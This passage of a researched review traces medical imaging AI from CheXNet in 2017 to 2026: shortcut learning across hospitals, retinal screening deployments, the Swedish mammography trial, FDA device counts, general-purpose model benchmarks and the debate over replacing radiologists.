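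The 2018 review *Convolutional neural networks* cited expert-level results on retinal photographs, skin images and lymph node slides, none of which are a radiologist's job to read. Litjens and colleagues had already warned that the retina and skin studies used small 2D colour images, much like the everyday photographs on which the networks were first trained. Most radiology uses 3D greyscale scans or several kinds of image at once, and no comparable pre-trained networks existed for them. The retina and skin studies shrank their images to 299×299 pixels, or about 89,000 positions, while a CT scan with 300 slices of 512×512 pixels has almost 79 million.

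The questions are also harder. Kawthalkar describes a CT scan of a 30-year-old with severe abdominal pain and a thickened small bowel. Tuberculosis, Crohn's disease and early cancer could all look like this, so the radiologist looks for clues in the lymph nodes, the lower lungs and other organs, and then checks the laboratory results.

### CheXNet and its labels

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) brought the comparison into radiology with *CheXNet: Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays with Deep Learning*. They trained a 121-layer network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, then compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 X-rays.

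The measure was the F1 score, the Dice coefficient applied to sets of images instead of sets of pixels. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The best radiologist scored 0.442, slightly more than CheXNet, so Mousa's statement that CheXNet is more accurate than a panel of radiologists is too strong. All the scores were low. The team had no independent evidence of who had pneumonia, so it scored each radiologist against the other three, and they often disagreed. The radiologists also had no patient history or earlier X-rays.

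The training labels drew the most criticism. A program had extracted them from written radiology reports. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, looked through the images in 2017 and found that many labels did not match what he saw. He also doubted that "pneumonia" was a sensible label for an image, since doctors diagnose it partly from symptoms and laboratory tests. The label errors cast doubt on CheXNet's scores for other diseases, which relied on the extracted labels. They don't invalidate the comparison on pneumonia, because the radiologists had labeled the 420 test images afresh.

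Such scores can be misleading, as the example of collapsed lungs shows. Most patients with that label in this collection already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a similar network and measured an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those who had no drain and so still needed the diagnosis.

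The CheXNet team's next study compared a new network with nine radiologists on 14 chest X-ray findings. The network matched the radiologists on ten findings, beat them on one and did worse on three. *Deep learning and artificial intelligence in radiology* (Yasaka and Abe, 2018) discusses the study along with two other chest X-ray papers.

### Pneumonia at other hospitals

External validation, which tests a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, soon showed that models could perform much worse at new hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from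 those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. In three of the study's five comparisons, networks did significantly worse at hospitals they had not trained on.

Part of the cause was that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34%) than in the NIH ones (1%). Another network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, using only the hospital, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network that learns this shortcut performs well on such a test set but worse at a hospital where the shortcut doesn't work.

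Radiologists tell a simpler version of this story. In a lecture at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), a radiologist described a program that detected pneumonia perfectly because every sick patient came from one hospital and every healthy one from another. But Zech and colleagues' networks had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, well above chance, so they had learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals.

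The problem extends beyond pneumonia. Mousa says accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, and describes a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they create bright streaks. Developers were slow to respond. Of the models in 2024 that reported how many sites supplied their test data, 38% had used a single hospital.

### Retinal screening in clinics

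In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis in any field of medicine. IDx-DR determines whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist and, unlike an assistive tool, does not need a clinician to review its output. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

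The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after a short training course. A specialist reading centre supplied the correct answers, using more detailed photographs and 3D scans of the retina. Among the 819 patients with complete results, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients. These scores are lower than those in the Google study, but the test was much more realistic.

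According to Mousa, IDx-DR is permitted only for adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to an eye care professional. The manufacturer compensates clinics that have followed these rules for damage from wrong results. IDx-DR did not replace any radiologists, because they don't read retinal photographs.

Google's retinal system had more trouble in practice. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the system could answer within minutes. But in its first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly.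 Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

The network itself was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) later tested it on 7,651 patients in Thailand. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and its specificity was nearly the same as theirs. The difficulties in the clinics came mostly from cameras, lighting, internet connections and referral rules.

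### COVID-19 and the end of the five years

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how quickly researchers could build useful imaging models. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 and kept 62 after screening for relevance and quality. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

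Many of the mistakes were basic. Some teams took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. Others used public collections that included images from one another, so the same X-ray could appear in both training and test data. Few teams tested their models at another hospital. Haste caused some of these mistakes, but Zech and colleagues had described this kind of shortcut two years earlier.

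Hinton's first deadline passed in October 2021. That prompted *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (2022), which tested a commercial program on one part of the exam that British radiologists must pass. Candidates have 35 minutes to read 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The program passed two of ten mock exams, with an accuracy of 79.5%, even though the researchers excluded the images it could not interpret. The 26 radiologists in the study averaged 84.8% accuracy and four passes. The study tested only one product on one kind of image, so it can't settle what the best software could do, but reading plain X-rays should have been among the easier parts of the job to automate.

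About 30% of radiologists were using AI in their work, according to the *2020 ACR Data Science Institute Artificial Intelligence Survey* (Allen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), which had 1,427 responses from members of the American College of Radiology. The true share may have been lower, because radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Only 20% of practices without AI planned to buy any within five years.

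The radiologist who lectured at UNMC about five years after Hinton's remark noted that he still had a job. He thought there was a huge difference between finding bleeding on a head CT and being sure that nothing else on the scan mattered. He said that in 2020 two national organisations had urged the FDA not to approve software that reads scans without a radiologist. He trained networks himself to outline parts of the brain, but the only AI he used every day was in his dictation software.

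## Trials, everyday use and radiologists' jobs, 2022 to 2026

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest clinical evidence on AI in radiology comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, a common European practice called double reading. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

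| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a proven reduction, which the confidence interval doesn't support.

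The gain in detection is much clearer. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI. The sensitivities in the table imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, a gain of about 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the rest of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one round earlier may still help the patient, but the trial did not measure deaths.

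An interim analysis found that AI cut the reading workload by 44%, from 2 readings per woman to about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight went to a second radiologist. American hospitals could not expect the same saving, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm in that interim analysis, a far better result than older computer-aided detection software achieved in American practice.

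*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women who had routine screening at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists read the mammograms of 260,739 of them with AI support. The software labelled some mammograms as normal, and it raised an alert if a radiologist dismissed one that it had classified as highly suspicious. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

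The German radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. But the German result agrees with the randomised trial, which makes it more believable.

### Do radiologists read better with AI?

Even when screening results improve, an individual radiologist may not make better decisions after seeing a program's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by having radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

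The AI alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when its predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patients' clinical histories did improve their accuracy.

The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. Radiologists also treated it as independent evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same image. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the program, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shadow may have misled both. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to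 both. The Swedish trial partly followed this approach by using the software to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Doctors may also lose skill when they rely on AI. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their rate of finding precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational and did not involve radiologists, so it is only a reason to check for the same effect in radiology.

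### Cleared devices and how many radiologists use them

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The latest decision on the FDA's list dates from 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

These are authorisations, not distinct products, because a new version of a device can get its own entry. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the 1,094 radiology entries up to the end of 2025. They could match 629 to a type of imaging or a use:

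| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| CT | 200 |
| Ultrasound | 124 |
| MRI | 109 |
| X-ray or fluoroscopy | 51 |
| Mammography | 44 |
| Dental imaging | 41 |
| Radiation therapy planning | 34 |
| Nuclear medicine | 26 |

The other 465 were general software for processing or managing images, so many entries have little to do with diagnosis. The total also does not measure how many hospitals use a device.

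Clearance also provides little evidence of whether patients benefit. About 96% of AI devices across all specialties reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

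About half of radiologists now use AI. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology, and 48% of 572 respondents said they used it, compared with 20% in a 2018 survey. An AuntMinnie opinion piece, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, puts the American share at roughly half, up from about 30% in a 2020 survey. These figures don't distinguish radiologists who use one tool occasionally from those who use several on every scan.

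### General-purpose models on medical images

Most authorised devices do one job, but general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini can produce an answer for any image, and patients already upload their scans to them. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, built a test of 50 difficult cases for such models. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

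The models improved quickly. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported a score of 51%.

In 2026 the lab released a harder test with 200 cases and tried 16 models on it. Models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". A confident answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. According to The Decoder, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

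So the remaining gap was largely in declining to answer when appropriate. That matters a lot if nobody checks the result, but less if a radiologist reads the scan anyway. Both tests used deliberately difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often a model would be wrong in ordinary work. The scores also go out of date quickly; Anthropic has already released a newer version of Fable.

### Draft reports and autonomous reading

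Writing the report takes up much of a radiologist's reading time, so software that drafts it could save time on every scan, including normal ones. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a drafting tool at Northwestern Medicine. Across about 24,000 X-ray studies, half of them with AI drafts, the average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Northwestern had developed the tool, and the study was not randomised. Even if the 15.5% saving is accurate, it is useful but far too small to make radiologists unnecessary.

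Commercial products are at an earlier stage in the United States. In June 2026 the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation gives a company faster access to reviewers but does not allow it to sell the product. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In September Mesko found no generative AI device on the FDA's list.

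Europe has gone further with autonomous tools. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Vara received a similar certification in September 2026 for normal breast screening exams, valid in 32 countries. Certification lets hospitals use the software this way, but national screening programmes must still decide whether to do so. The large German study of Vara's software doesn't show whether they should, because radiologists in that study still read the mammograms.

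### Radiologists' jobs

The job market has moved in the opposite direction to what Hinton's advice implied. In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) counted 37,482 radiologists who treated Medicare patients in 2023 and projected 47,119 by 2055, even if the number of training posts stayed the same. Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Mayo is a large, wealthy hospital group and is not typical, but it also uses a lot of AI, so a lack of access to the technology is unlikely to explain its hiring.

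Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

Medscape, a medical news company, reported average pay for radiologists of $520,000 in 2025, while Doximity, a professional network for doctors, reported about $571,000. Neither is an official average, because both rely on doctors who volunteer their earnings. They also survey different groups, so it is better to measure growth within one series. Medscape's average rose 48% in ten years while consumer prices rose by about a third, so pay rose a little over 10% after inflation.

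Britain is also short of radiologists. In its 2024 workforce census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country had 29% fewer senior radiologists than it needed and predicted a 39% shortfall by 2029. The number of radiologists grew by 4.7% that year, while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in reporting a shortage, but the difference between the growth rates is harder to dismiss.

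### Why demand has continued

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, as the 36% figure from 2012 suggests. This is the usual explanation for why AI has not replaced radiologists, but their other duties may not be the main protection. If they were, remote readers should have started losing work first, and there is little sign of that in a market with record vacancies.

A simpler reason is that software has not yet saved radiologists much time. Curtis Langlotz, who coined the line about radiologists who use AI, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every finding. Tools also lose accuracy at new hospitals, which adds to the checking. And they cover little of a radiologist's work. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for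 about 60% of models but only a small share of scans.

This explanation is getting weaker, though. Blake describes an FDA-cleared tool that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions, and general-purpose models are improving on a much wider range of images.

Rules and payment also hold back adoption. IntuitionLabs cites a trade report from mid-2024 that Medicare's administrators had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), MedScout, which sells market data to the industry, found that payment determines which imaging tools become widely used and that hospitals buy AI to add capacity, not to replace radiologists. This evidence isn't independent, but it fits the history of computer-aided detection, which spread after Medicare began paying for it. Liability is another obstacle. According to Mousa,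 some malpractice insurers exclude AI from their cover, so a hospital that removed the radiologist might have to carry the risk itself.

The European certifications should help distinguish between these explanations. If hospitals there can legally drop the radiologist from normal screening exams and still don't, something other than approval rules must be stopping them.

Cheaper reading may also lead to more scans, as it apparently did when hospitals replaced film with digital images. This could protect jobs in future, but AI has not made reading much cheaper yet, so demand is growing mainly for other reasons. Christensen and colleagues expect the use of imaging in the United States to rise by 17% to 27% by 2055 because of population growth and ageing. New guidelines also recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, which will add to the workload in Germany.

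In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists working with AI to read most scans and to become much more efficient. In an interview that year he said that if doctors became five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price. He had thus dropped the assumption behind his advice on training, that demand was limited.

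### The Katz dispute

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, made a bolder claim than Hinton's revised forecast. He told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that he proposed having AI do the first reading in breast screening, with radiologists checking only the abnormal results. He expected major savings and wider access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said the approach would be "a game-changer".

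Some evidence supports the narrow version of this proposal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared software with radiologists on 115,973 past cases from five screening services. The software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. In 10,000 women, that is about 18 more cancers found and 100 more women recalled. Neither this study nor the Swedish trial tested what Katz wants to do, because the software's decisions in this study did not affect anyone's care and the Swedish trial kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram.

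David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the forum that its software wrongly clears only about 3 in 10,000 women who are not at high risk. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how long doctors followed the women. In the Swedish trial, about 15 in 10,000 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, and a short follow-up would have missed most of these cancers.

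The evidence for Katz's wider claim is much weaker. Breast screening suits software unusually well because the radiologist is mainly looking for cancer and most mammograms show none. The studies of mammograms provide no evidence that AI could replace radiologists who read CT scans of the abdomen. Katz also spoke of changing New York's rules, but federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so the state could not make the change alone.

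Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause "patient harm and death". His claim also goes further than the evidence supports, at least for screening mammograms. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthened physicians' expertise but not technology that replaced it. Both sides have money at stake, since Katz wants to spend less on radiologists and radiologists want to keep their jobs.

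Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists with AI would save. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his estimate that radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion annual budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, before the cost of the software. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.
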